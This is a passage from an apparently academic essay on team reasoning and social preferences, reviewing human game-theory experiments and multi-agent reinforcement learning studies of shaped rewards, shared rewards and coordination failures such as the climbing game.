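Game 4 also shows that few people were trying to exploit a cooperative partner. A selfish player who expected her partner to choose C would have chosen E, which paid £9 instead of £8, but only 7 per cent did.

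The experiment is less successful at ruling out social preferences. If prosocial players expect their partners to choose at random, they choose C in Games 1 and 5 only if they value a stranger's payoff at more than 3 times and 1.25 times their own, respectively, which is hardly plausible. But depending on the game, between 76 and 88 per cent of the players who chose C expected their partners to choose C too. With that expectation, C is the better choice for players who value their partner's payoff at more than 1/3 of their own, or more than 1/2 in Game 3.

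Colman and colleagues argue that these players must have deliberately rejected individual payoff maximization, since each of them could have earned more by switching to another action. They are right if they mean that the players weren't simply trying to earn the most money for themselves. But a benefactor who expected her partner to choose C would also have chosen C. This also weakens their later reply to Van Lange, that social preferences could explain their findings only if players ignored what others were likely to do. Prosocial preferences don't explain why so many people expected their partners to choose C.

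### Telling people that they belong together

Many experimenters have found that people cooperate more in dilemmas when they feel part of a group. This could happen in at least three ways. A member may care more about the others' payoffs, she may expect more cooperation from them, or she may start to ask what the group should do.

Some evidence favours the view that group identity transforms payoffs. Colman and colleagues cite three experiments by David De Cremer and Mark Van Vugt, which suggested that people with a stronger group identity cooperate more because they value the collective good more, not because they trust each other more.

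Expectations matter in other experiments. Guala, Mittone and Ploner, in *Group membership, team preferences, and expectations*, used a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two possible actions and varied what players knew about each other's group membership. Belonging to the same group consistently raised cooperation only when it was common knowledge. When one player knew more about it than the other, the effect was inconsistent. They also tried three ways of creating a group identity, one of which didn't work.

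This counts against a simple theory in which people care more about members of their own group. On that theory, someone has a reason to cooperate as soon as she knows that her partner is a fellow member, whether or not he knows the same about her. Bacharach's basic theory of team reasoning, by contrast, requires common knowledge that both players identify with the group.

However, inequity-averse players also cooperate only if they expect others to cooperate. Common knowledge of group membership could raise that expectation and so change their choices without changing how they reason. Guala and colleagues' result therefore refutes unconditional kindness to group members more clearly than it supports team reasoning.

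*Testing team reasoning* cites a 2017 study by Simon Gächter and colleagues of how closeness between people affects their play in weak-link games, in which everyone's payoff depends on whoever contributes least. Closeness had a larger effect than a simple theory of concern for others could explain, even with that concern at its maximum. This result comes close to the first kind of test, in which no plausible weight on others' payoffs is large enough to explain what people do, but it doesn't show whether closeness works through team reasoning or through better expectations of what others will contribute.

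### Friends and strangers

*Testing team reasoning* combines both approaches in two experiments designed to change group identification in games that pay both players the same. Players saw a set of cards marked with values, and each won a card's value if both chose that card. Each player saw the cards in a different random order, so they could use only the values to coordinate.

In one game the cards were worth 10, 10, 10, 9, 9 and 1. If both players choose a 10, they expect about 3.33, as in Karpus and Gold's matching game. If both choose a 9, they match half the time and expect 4.5, and if both choose the 1, they get 1 for certain. A team reasoner who wants the highest expected payoff should therefore choose a 9, which distinguishes her from someone who always picks the highest number and from someone who picks the odd one out.

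The first experiment took place online with 632 British and American students. Some participants went through a procedure meant to create a feeling of "we". They counted words such as "we" and "our" in a text, learned that they shared a nationality and a political preference with their partners, and knew that a single die roll would decide whether both partners' winnings tripled. The others counted words such as "they", learned nothing about such similarities, and each had a separate roll.

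At the end, the experimenters measured identification by asking participants to choose a picture of two overlapping circles to represent themselves and their partners. The average closeness score was 3.28 in the "we" condition and 3.12 in the other condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also made the team's choice about equally often. Because the procedure did not noticeably change identification, the experiment can't show what identification causes.

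The manipulation did make people think they were more similar to their partners, so it can test social projection. If people coordinate by expecting others to choose as they do, this greater perceived similarity should have changed their choices, but choices didn't differ between the two conditions. The evidence is mixed, though, because across both conditions, people who thought their partners were more similar to them made the team's choice slightly more often, with a correlation of 0.15.

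Participants who felt closer to their partners also made the team's choice slightly more often. The correlation was 0.18, so differences in closeness accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in these choices. Social preferences are an unlikely explanation because each match paid both players the same. But the experimenters measured closeness after the games, and people who had been trying to coordinate may have felt closer as a result.

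The second experiment changed closeness much more successfully. The experimenters asked 220 people to come to a laboratory at Royal Holloway, University of London, with a friend, and had each play 20 games with either the friend or a stranger. Average closeness was 4.53 between friends and 2.20 between strangers. If identification leads people to reason as a team, the friends should have made the team's choice more often. Friends made it in 10.0 games on average and strangers in 9.6, not a significant difference. Friends also coordinated no better than strangers.

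Among strangers, closeness again went with more team choices, with a correlation of 0.25, but among friends the correlation was only 0.07. Friends' choices depended more on whether they thought their partners cared mainly about matching or about winning a large amount. The experimenters suggest that friends used their knowledge of each other to predict each other's choices and then chose accordingly. If so, they overestimated that knowledge, because they guessed what their partners cared about no better than chance.

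This explanation is reasonable, but the experimenters proposed it after seeing the results. Closeness may also mean something different between friends, who can like each other a lot without thinking of themselves as a team in a card game. Either way, the experiment met the requirements for a strong test better than the others, and greater closeness didn't lead to more team choices.

The experimenters also sorted participants by their whole pattern of choices, classifying 46 per cent of those who played with strangers as team reasoners, but only 21 per cent of those who played with friends. This difference seems to go against the theory, but it may depend partly on where the line between the types fell in each condition. The experimenters sorted the two conditions separately, and friends made slightly more team choices on average than strangers did.

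Asking people how they chose doesn't settle the question either. In the online experiment, 47 per cent said they picked the card whose value stood out, and 32 per cent said they always picked one of the highest. The first group felt slightly closer to their partners. But a person can look for a card that stands out because she is asking what the pair should do, or because she expects her partner to notice it.

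### Cooperating when the group has nothing to gain

People sometimes cooperate even when it can't make the group better off. In a 2023 Twitter poll, respondents chose between a red pill and a blue pill. If more than half chose blue, everyone would live. Otherwise, only those who chose red would live. Everyone would also live if they all chose red, but 65 per cent of the more than 68,000 respondents chose blue.

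Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025), in *Unrewarded Cooperation*, turned this into an experiment with 98 people in groups of seven. In the basic version, which 42 of them played, the safe option always paid £1. The cooperative option also paid £1 if at least four members chose it, but otherwise paid nothing. Each group played ten rounds and saw the result after each one. In this version, participants cooperated 70 per cent of the time.

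If everyone chooses the safe option, each person is guaranteed £1, and no other plan for the group pays more. A high rate of cooperation therefore does not by itself show that people are doing their part in the group's best plan.

Concern for others explains the result more easily, as long as people expect some of the others to cooperate. Suppose a player thinks each of the other six will cooperate with probability 0.7. The chance that two or fewer will is about 7 per cent, and in that case cooperating costs her £1. The chance that exactly three will is about 19 per cent, and then her cooperation saves each of those three £1. She should cooperate if she values the others' payoffs at more than about an eighth of her own. A team reasoner could cooperate for the same reason, but neither account explains why the others are at risk in the first place.

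Konovalov and colleagues found that a standard model of social preferences, which counts a person's own payoff, the total payoff and the lowest payoff, could explain the average rate of cooperation. In that model, the size of the rewards shouldn't matter. But when they doubled the reward to £2, cooperation fell to 44 per cent, and they had to extend the model to explain the fall. The fall is uncertain, because only two groups of seven played for the higher reward. Still, the extension shows that proponents of social preferences can also end up changing the utilities after seeing what people do.

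### How many people reason as a team?

No single share of team reasoners fits all these experiments. In the Leicester games in which level-1 reasoning didn't also lead to C, a little over half of the participants made the team's choice. In the card games, the experimenters classified 40 per cent of the online participants as team reasoners, close to the 46 per cent among strangers in the laboratory. In the Trento games, the share who made the team's choice ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the payoffs.

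These figures measure how many people made choices that fit the theory, which may be more or fewer than the number who reasoned that way. They can include benefactors who were optimistic about their partners and exclude circumspect team reasoners who doubted theirs.

The evidence for team reasoning is strongest in one-shot coordination games where the players' interests coincide and they can work out a single best plan, especially when that plan gives both players the same payoff and isn't what a level-1 player would choose. In dilemmas, people often make the choice that is best for the team, but concern for others is usually a good explanation too.

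A person almost certainly doesn't reason the same way everywhere. Many of the Leicester participants stopped choosing the team option when the story changed from charity to poker, and most of the Trento students also switched between games. A mixture of two fixed types, team reasoners and level-k players, may fit the totals in one set of games, but it doesn't describe individuals very well.

Social preferences and team reasoning can also coexist in one person, as Gold's account allows. The Leicester data could have tested part of this, because the same people answered questions that resemble a measure of social value orientation and then played abstract games. But Colman and colleagues report only aggregate results, so we don't know whether the people who chose the largest total in the stories also chose C. A better test would measure each person's orientation, then have them play both dilemmas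 and games in which both players receive the same payoff. If prosocial people made the team's choice more often in the dilemmas but not in the same-payoff games, concern for others and team reasoning would look like separate tendencies.

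## Social preferences built into the rewards of learning agents

Experimenters have to infer people's social preferences from their choices. With artificial agents this is unnecessary, because a designer can write the preferences into the reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, its reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. Over many episodes, this pushes the agent towards policies with a high expected value of

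r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents train in an environment where their actions affect one another's rewards. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of that environment. Suppose the designer adds half of a partner's reward to the agent's own. The learning algorithm doesn't change. It still adjusts only the agent's own actions in response to what the others do, and it never searches for the combination of actions that is best for the group. This is a payoff transformation by construction, in which the environment's rewards correspond to the given matrix and the shaped rewards correspond to the effective matrix.

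### Pooled rewards in the Stag Hunt

An early example is the prosocial learner of Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. Its utility is:

u = (1 − α) × (own reward) + α × (partner's reward)

At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1/2 it counts both rewards equally, which amounts to pooling them. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, hunting stag is the better choice if the partner does so with probability above 0.75(1 − α). Pooling the rewards therefore lowers the threshold from 75 to 37.5 per cent, the same threshold as for hunters who cared about their combined payoff. Hunting rabbit together remains an equilibrium for every α below 1, because each agent gets 3 from it and would get only 3α from hunting stag alone.

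Pooling affects which equilibrium the agents are likely to reach. Peysakhovich and Lerer imagine that each agent starts with some belief about its partner, makes the best reply, and revises the belief after seeing what the partner does. The pair ends up hunting stag if both beliefs start above the agents' thresholds, and rabbit if both start below. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule. The table shows how often each case arises with our payoffs if every starting belief is equally likely and a prosocial agent has α = 1/2.

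| Pair | Sure to reach stag | Sure to reach rabbit | Depends on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One prosocial | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both prosocial | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either agent's α enlarges the set of starting points that lead to stag, and that with a high enough α, learning settles only on stag. That can require extreme altruism. With Aumann's payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, α has to exceed 7/8, and in our version even 7/8 isn't enough. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoid values above 1/2, since a nearly selfless agent may learn a policy that is bad both for itself and for the pair.

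In their simulations of the two-player game, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. The benefit was less reliable with five agents. When four agents each played only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all five hunted stag, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when all five played with one another. In a weak-link game, where only the lowest effort counts, the agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. An agent that raises its effort alone lowers its own payoff and benefits nobody, so concern for the others gives it no reason to try harder. Prosocial agents face the same obstacle at joint Low in Hi-Lo.

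Exploration also affects whether prosocial preferences help. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's grid version of the stag hunt, the stag runs towards the nearest agent. Early in training, when the agents move randomly, the nearest agent often meets the stag alone and loses points. If only one agent is prosocial, it learns to avoid the stag as a selfish agent does, so the pair does much better only if both are prosocial.

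### Guilt and envy over time

The Stag Hunt rewards players immediately, but in many dilemmas the consequences of a choice take time to appear. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents in two such games. Agents in both games collect apples worth 1 each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and never grow back in an area where the agents have picked them all. In both games an agent can also fine another, in which case it loses 1 and the target loses 50.

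Hughes and colleagues adapted Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion. Agents rarely eat apples at the same moment, so comparing their rewards step by step would make little sense. Each agent therefore has a running total e, in which old rewards gradually fade. With N agents, the reward for one of them at each step is:

u = r − [α/(N − 1)] × Σ max(eⱼ − e, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] × Σ max(e − eⱼ, 0)

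The sums run over the other agents, j. Hughes and colleagues liken α, the dislike of being behind, to envy and β, the dislike of being ahead, to guilt. (This α is unrelated to the one in the prosocial learner's utility.)

Ordinary selfish learners failed in both games. In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem but envy did not. In a group of five guilty agents, two came to clean the river regularly, because cleaning produces more apples for the others and so reduces the cleaner's lead. In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt. Even one envious agent among five could keep the group from stripping the trees by fining the agents that took too much, but the fines wasted much of the group's reward. Guilt avoided that waste in Cleanup, but it worked only when most of the group had it, because selfish agents could easily exploit guilty ones.

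Hughes and colleagues then delayed the guilt or envy so that it arrived some time after the behaviour that caused it, and the benefit disappeared. Unless the delay was long enough for discounting to matter much, it hardly changed the agents' preferences over whole episodes. But it made it harder for them to learn which actions led to which rewards, a problem called temporal credit assignment. A social preference in a reward therefore makes cooperation more valuable and can also give an early signal of harm that would otherwise show up only hundreds of steps later. When shaped rewards improve cooperation, either effect may be responsible.

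### Social value orientation as a target

McKee and colleagues took the given and effective matrices directly from interdependence theory. They gave each agent a target angle for its social value orientation (SVO) and compared it with the angle of the rewards it observed:

observed angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

u = own reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|

Here w is the weight of the penalty for missing the target. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies when an agent eats its last apple. Each population had 30 agents, five of which played in each 1,000-step episode. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the collective return, which is the group's average total reward, and a measure of equality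 from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

| Targets | Return, HarvestPatch | Return, Cleanup | Equality, HarvestPatch | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | −9.9 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 1.1 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,552.7 | 563.8 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, around 45° | 764.1 | 6.3 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, around 60° | 860.9 | 318.5 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
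| Mixed, around 75° | 1,167.9 | 1,938.5 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The formula rewards a target ratio of payoffs rather than a larger total, which helps explain the poor results at 45 degrees, a setting psychologists would call prosocial in a person. An agent with this target avoids the penalty whether everyone gets 1 or everyone gets 10, and it prefers the second outcome only because its own payoff is 9 higher. McKee and colleagues compare this setting to inequity aversion. An agent with a target of 0 degrees is partly a competitor rather than simply selfish, because the formula penalizes it when the others earn anything.

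The high returns also warrant caution. McKee and colleagues chose the values of w that gave purely altruistic populations the highest returns, then used them for every population. Different values might have suited the other populations better. They also trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75 degrees, so we can't tell whether the excellent result in Cleanup came from the mixture of targets or from a better average target. Their statistical analysis found some benefit from a wider spread of targets in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

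The individual agents behaved as their targets would suggest. In one successful population for each game, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river, left more of the last apples unpicked and kept further from the others, which protected the patches. They also tended to start cleaning while there were still apples to pick. Each agent had learned this by adjusting its own behaviour to its own shaped reward, although it looks like taking part in a sensible group plan.

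A later version drops the target ratio. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a weighted sum:

u = own reward × cos θ + average reward of the others × sin θ

This is Edgeworth's formula in another form, with tan θ as the coefficient of sympathy. An angle of 0 degrees makes an agent purely selfish, and 45 degrees makes it weigh its own reward and the others' average equally.

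Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with angles from −15 to 75 degrees in several games, including a Stag Hunt that gives each agent 4 for joint stag, 2 for rabbit and 0 for hunting stag alone. Selfish agents learned to hunt rabbit, and agents with higher angles cooperated more. This is as expected, because a selfish agent prefers stag only if the chance that its partner will hunt stag is above 50 per cent, and this threshold falls to about 18 per cent at 60 degrees and 11 per cent at 75 degrees. Joint rabbit is still an equilibrium at all these angles. A selfish agent that then trained with this varied population learned to hunt stag with partners that did so and rabbit with the others, so selfish learners can also become conditional cooperators if they meet the right partners.

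In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) used Coins, a game that needs no coordination. A player gets 1 for any coin it picks up, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is in the other player's colour. An agent that values its partner's reward at more than half its own should leave its partner's coins alone, whatever the partner does. Agents with a target of 45 degrees learned to do so, and selfish ones did not. People who played with both kinds found the 45-degree agents warmer and preferred them. Like the decomposable games used in experiments on people, Coins shows that altered payoffs can produce cooperation, but behaviour in the game can't show whether players cooperate for this reason or because they are doing their part in a group plan.

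### Rewards for oneself, one's team and everyone

A designer can also share rewards within small teams. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided agents into teams and gave each member the team's average reward. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. If an agent doesn't know who its partner will be, it should cooperate when the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c). With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, this threshold is one third. Bowen Baker's randomized social preferences (2020), which they cite, also share rewards among only some of the agents, under uncertainty.

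The agents knew which team their partner belonged to. When the benefit was 2, they cooperated with teammates and defected against everyone else, as we would expect. When it was 5, they learned to cooperate with non-teammates too. Neither the game's payoffs nor team reasoning on behalf of the small teams obviously explains this. In a later paper, the same researchers suggest that successful cooperation with teammates gives such a strong learning signal that cooperation carries over to other partners, and that sharing rewards makes the signal less noisy. If they are right, cooperation can also be a by-product of how agents learn.

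That later paper, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, combines three kinds of reward. An agent's "credo" consists of three weights that add up to 1:

u = ψ × (own reward) + φ × (team's average) + ω × (everyone's average)

Six agents in three teams of two played Cleanup. The table shows some of the results.

| Weight on self, team, everyone | Average reward per agent |
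|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299.4 |

Agents that shared all rewards equally did worse than agents that were a little selfish. In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned the river and only two picked apples. With a weight of 0.2 on their own reward, two cleaned and four picked, which was a much better division of labour. High weights on the small teams often worked too, because two of the teams each supplied one cleaner and one picker. So agreeing completely on the goal was not enough for the agents to find a good way of achieving it.

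### Lazy agents and free riders

Radke and colleagues suspect that fully shared rewards made it too hard for the agents to learn what their own actions contributed. If six agents split everything equally, each receives 1/6 of the reward for every apple, no matter who picks it. If an agent stands still while the others pick apples, the algorithm will reinforce standing still. Researchers call this the lazy-agent problem, which Hughes and colleagues credit to 2017 work by Peter Sunehag and colleagues. It gets worse as the group grows, because each agent's own contribution becomes a smaller part of what it receives. Hughes and colleagues chose not to simply pool the rewards, partly because of this problem and partly because pooling assumes the altruism whose origin they wanted to study.

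McKee and colleagues found an unusual division of labor among their altruistic agents. Every agent preferred that the others have the apples, but some agents still had to eat them. Most worked for the group, while a few specialized in collecting the rewards, contrary to their own altruistic targets. These populations therefore combined high returns with low equality. McKee and colleagues note the parallel with interdependence theorists' earlier warning that two altruists can do badly together.

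However, specialization isn't always a failure. McKee and colleagues consider it a flaw that their altruistic agents learned narrow roles instead of general skills, whereas Radke and colleagues argue that successful teams often depend on specialists. In Cleanup, the group needs some agents to clean and others to pick. Four cleaners and two pickers is the wrong division, and a shared goal alone doesn't determine which job each of the six should take.

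One response is to combine altruism with a concern for fairness. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used this utility for two agents with positive rewards:

u = [α × (own reward)^ρ + (1 − α) × (other's reward)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and a ρ below 1 makes unequal rewards worth less. Suppose α is 1/2. If ρ is 1, rewards of 8 and 2 are worth 5, the same as two rewards of 5. If ρ is 1/2, the rewards of 8 and 2 are worth only 4.5. Wei and colleagues applied the formula to the agents' expected future rewards, so that the agents would aim for a fair outcome over the rest of the episode.

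They tested it in a two-agent version of Cleanup in which half of all attempts to clean failed. With equally pooled rewards, one agent did almost all the cleaning in all ten runs. With the combined preference, both cleaned in nine of the ten, and the pair's reward per step rose from 0.18 to 0.31. In the ordinary version of the game, both cleaned in only six of ten runs. Altruism alone didn't have this effect. When Wei and colleagues made the weight on an agent's own reward very small, the rewards and the work became much less equal. The result is a useful proof of concept, but the experiments used pairs of agents with weights selected for the task, and larger groups have more ways to divide the work badly.

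Wei and colleagues use the term "free rider" for the agent that doesn't clean. The term fits selfish agents, because the idle one gains at its partner's expense. But when rewards are pooled equally, both agents receive the same amount, so the idle one gains nothing by leaving the work to its partner. The pair are better described as benefactors with a poor plan. Perhaps the idle agent would improve the pair's reward by cleaning, but noise in the shared reward keeps it from learning this. Or perhaps it wouldn't help for the idle agent to start cleaning, because its partner has learned to clean but not to pick, so the extra apples would go to waste. The pair would then be at an equilibrium like joint Low, and could do better only if both agents changed at once.

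Better credit assignment would solve the first problem but not the second. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could hold one agent's policy fixed, make the other agent clean, and measure the pair's total reward. The same test would work for the six agents in Cleanup. If the total rose when one of the four cleaners started picking apples instead, the agents had failed to learn something in their own interest. If it fell, each agent was already making the best reply to the others, and a clearer reward signal would not have led any of them to change alone.

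## What independent learners reach when they share one reward

In Cleanup, agents that shared all their rewards still divided the work badly, and this may have been partly because the shared reward was noisy. Noise matters much less in a game as small as Hi-Lo, so it is easier to tell in such games whether a common reward makes agents act as a single agent.

A single learner that chose both players' actions in Hi-Lo would have four options, worth 2, 1, 0 and 0, and could try each one and settle on the best. Two independent learners with the same reward have only two options each, and the value of each option depends on what the other learner does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that if the partner's policy stays fixed, such a learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, whose solution is a best reply to that policy. The shared reward gives each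 learner the team utility as its own goal, but each still chooses only its own action, so the two play a game among benefactors.

As with Bacharach's benefactors, the best joint policy is an equilibrium, but other equilibria can be worse. Garrido-Merchán proves this for tasks in which agents act over many steps and observe different things, and adds that there is no upper limit on how much worse they can be. In his example, both agents get 0 if both choose the first action, K if both choose the second, and −P if they choose differently. Both choosing the first action is an equilibrium for any positive P, however large K is.

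### What the convergence proofs guarantee

A shared reward makes learning more orderly. If the agents take turns, and each changes its action only when this raises its reward, then every change raises everyone's reward. In a finite game, the changes must therefore stop. They stop when no agent can raise the reward by changing its own action alone, which is a Nash equilibrium, or what team theorists call a person-by-person optimal plan. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that Nash equilibria and person-by-person optimal plans are equivalent in cooperative tasks with many states.

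The argument fails if the agents all change at once. If one agent in Hi-Lo chooses High and the other Low, and each switches to its best reply, they swap actions and still get 0. They can keep swapping forever. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) avoids such cycles by having each agent move only part of the way towards its best reply. Earlier work showed that these smoothed updates reach an approximate equilibrium in Markov potential games, a class that includes tasks with a shared reward.

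*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) also proves that its alternating procedure reaches an approximate equilibrium. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) proves that, in a class of potential games, the most any agent could gain by changing its policy alone shrinks to zero when all agents take small enough gradient steps at once. Neither result guarantees that the agents reach the best equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists no general guarantee of convergence for independent Q-learning, a common algorithm in which each agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward its own actions lead to.

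These limits, such as getting stuck at joint Low, come from searching locally rather than from the agents being separate. *Towards Principled Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the fact that when agents share one objective, their independent gradient steps add up to a single gradient step on the joint policy. A central program that adjusted both agents' probabilities in the same small steps would therefore follow the same path and stop in the same place. A team reasoner can get from Low to High because she compares whole plans and doesn't have to pass through the worse ones in between.

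### Hi-Lo from a random start

One simple learning rule makes an action more likely after each reward, in proportion to the reward's size. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes, Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997 that such learning approaches the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. Under this equation, an action becomes more likely if it earns more than the agent's current average, and less likely if it earns less. If both learners choose High with probability p, High earns 2p on average and Low earns 1 − p, so p changes at the rate:

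p(1 − p)(3p − 1)

This is positive when p is above 1/3 and negative when p is below it, so a pair that starts at 0.4 moves to High and one that starts at 0.3 moves to Low. At exactly 1/3 nothing changes on average, but any chance success moves the pair toward High or Low. A selfish player, or one with any degree of sympathy, uses the same threshold to choose between High and Low.

The two learners can start at different probabilities. Under the replicator equation, a pair that starts at 0.5 and 0.2 still reaches High, because the second learner moves up faster than the first moves down. A pair that starts at 0.5 and 0.15 ends at Low.

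Untrained learners usually start by choosing each action equally often. Since 1/2 is above the threshold of 1/3, they learn to choose High. Reaching High from a random start is therefore not evidence of team reasoning. Like a level-1 player, each learner has found the best reply to a partner who chooses at random, but it has done so by experience. Garrido-Merchán gets a similar result in a game that pays 3 for the better match and 1 for the worse, where each agent replies to the frequencies of its partner's past actions. The threshold in that game is 1/4, so agents that start with a belief of 0.49 that their partner will choose the better action choose it themselves from the first step.

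Ordinary exploration doesn't move a pair away from Low once both agents have settled on it. Suppose each agent picks an action at random one time in ten. Each then plays High 5 per cent of the time, so its partner earns 0.1 on average from trying High and 0.95 from playing Low. Each agent correctly learns from its experience to stay with Low.

### The climbing game

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced a game in 1998 in which even a random start leads independent learners away from the best outcome. It is now known as the climbing game. Both agents receive the number in the cell:

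| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The agents get the highest reward, 11, when they choose C and X. But with a partner who chooses at random, the row agent averages 3.67 from A, −7.67 from B and −6.33 from C, and the column agent averages −6.33 from X, −5.67 from Y and 1.67 from Z. So the row agent learns to choose A and the column agent Z, which gives them a reward of 5.

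From there they improve one agent at a time. With the row agent playing A, the column agent raises the reward to 6 by switching to Y. The row agent then raises it to 7 by switching to B. Now neither can improve alone. If the row agent tries C or the column agent tries X, both get −30. They would have to switch together to reach 11.

Researchers call this relative overgeneralization. An agent prefers an action that does tolerably with most of its partner's actions to one that does best when the partner makes the right choice. C is excellent with X and terrible with Y, so an agent that averages over both never learns how good C can be. Even if the row agent knew that its partner would choose either X or Y, C would be its best action only if X were more than about 77 per cent likely. The pair has difficulty reaching 11, but once there it stays unless the agents choose at random about half the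 time or more.

The agents can also stop at the worst equilibrium. In a game that Garrido-Merchán works through, both agents receive 10, 6 or 4 if they match on the first, second or third action. They receive −20 if one chooses the first action and the other chooses the second, and 0 for any other mismatch. Against a random partner, the three actions average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so both agents choose the third and receive 4. This is already an equilibrium, so they don't make even the small improvements possible in the climbing game.

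He attributes this to the wide spread of the best action's payoffs, but these learners are not averse to risk and respond only to the average. Raising the 10 to 40 doubles the spread, but it also raises that action's average to 6.67, and both agents then choose it immediately.

In Bardsley and Ule's number-matching game, which has the same structure, most people avoided this outcome by choosing 10. Independent learners that started at random would instead favour 2 or 3 at first, and a match on either is an equilibrium.

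### Does risk dominance explain it?

Garrido-Merchán attributes such failures to a conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance. He thinks that the two conflict even in his two-action game with payoffs of 0, K and −P, and that independent learners tend to follow risk dominance.

But the criteria agree in that game. Against a random partner, the first action averages −P/2 and the second averages (K − P)/2, so the second is better whenever K is positive. A learner should choose the second action if its partner chooses it with probability above P/(K + 2P), which is always less than 1/2. When the penalty P is much larger than K, this threshold is close to 1/2 and a slightly unlucky start can lead the pair to the worse equilibrium, but the better one is still risk-dominant.

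The better equilibrium is also risk-dominant in every game in which two players share one payoff and have two actions each. Suppose the better equilibrium pays a, the worse pays b, and the two mismatches pay c and d. Harsanyi and Selten's test, which also covers asymmetric games, multiplies the losses each player would suffer by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The products are (a − c)(a − d) for the better equilibrium and (b − c)(b − d) for the worse. Since a is larger than b, and b is at least as large as c and d, the first product is always larger.

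This also helps explain why pooled rewards worked well for pairs in the Stag Hunt. Hunting rabbit is risk-dominant when the hunters have separate payoffs, but pooling makes hunting stag together risk-dominant.

The conflict can arise once there are more actions. In the climbing game, the outcomes worth 11 and 7 are both equilibria. If we delete A and Z, the row agent averages −9.5 from C and −11.5 from B against a random partner, and the column agent likewise averages −9.5 from X and −11.5 from Y. Learners that started at random would then go straight to 11. In the full game, the safe actions, A and Z, keep them from reaching 11, even though neither agent is using its safe action when they stop.

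Adding players can have the same effect. Suppose three agents share a reward of 2 if all choose High, 1 if all choose Low, 0 if exactly one chooses High, and −4 if exactly two do. Both unanimous outcomes are equilibria. Against two random partners, High averages −1.5 and Low averages −0.75, so learners that start by choosing at random settle on Low.

Private information can do it too, because an agent then chooses among policies rather than single actions. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two rescuers look for a victim behind one of two doors. Each gets a private signal that is correct 80 per cent of the time. They score 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and −20 if they split up. The best plan is to ignore the signals and always enter an agreed door, which averages 0. If both follow their signals, they average −0.4 because they split up too often.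 But against a partner who picks doors at random, following the signal averages −7 and always entering one door averages −10. Two learners that start without a bias towards either door will therefore learn to follow their signals, and neither can then raise the score by changing only its own policy.

Garrido-Merchán also argues that noisy learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium even when it pays less. His evidence is a Stag Hunt that pays 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting rabbit and 1 for hunting stag alone. The agents reconsider their actions one at a time and usually pick the better reply, making fewer mistakes as a parameter β increases. At β = 2, both agents hunt rabbit 85 per cent of the time and both hunt stag 12 per cent of the time. At β = 10, both hunt rabbit more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

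Those hunters have separate payoffs, however. When agents share a reward, rare mistakes under this learning rule instead favour the best outcome in the long run. The rule depends only on what an agent gains by switching. In his Stag Hunt, an agent gains 1 by matching a partner who hunts stag and 2 by matching one who hunts rabbit, the same as the gains from matching Low and High in Hi-Lo. Agents following this rule in Hi-Lo would therefore spend 85 per cent of the time at joint High when β = 2, and nearly all of it when β = 10.

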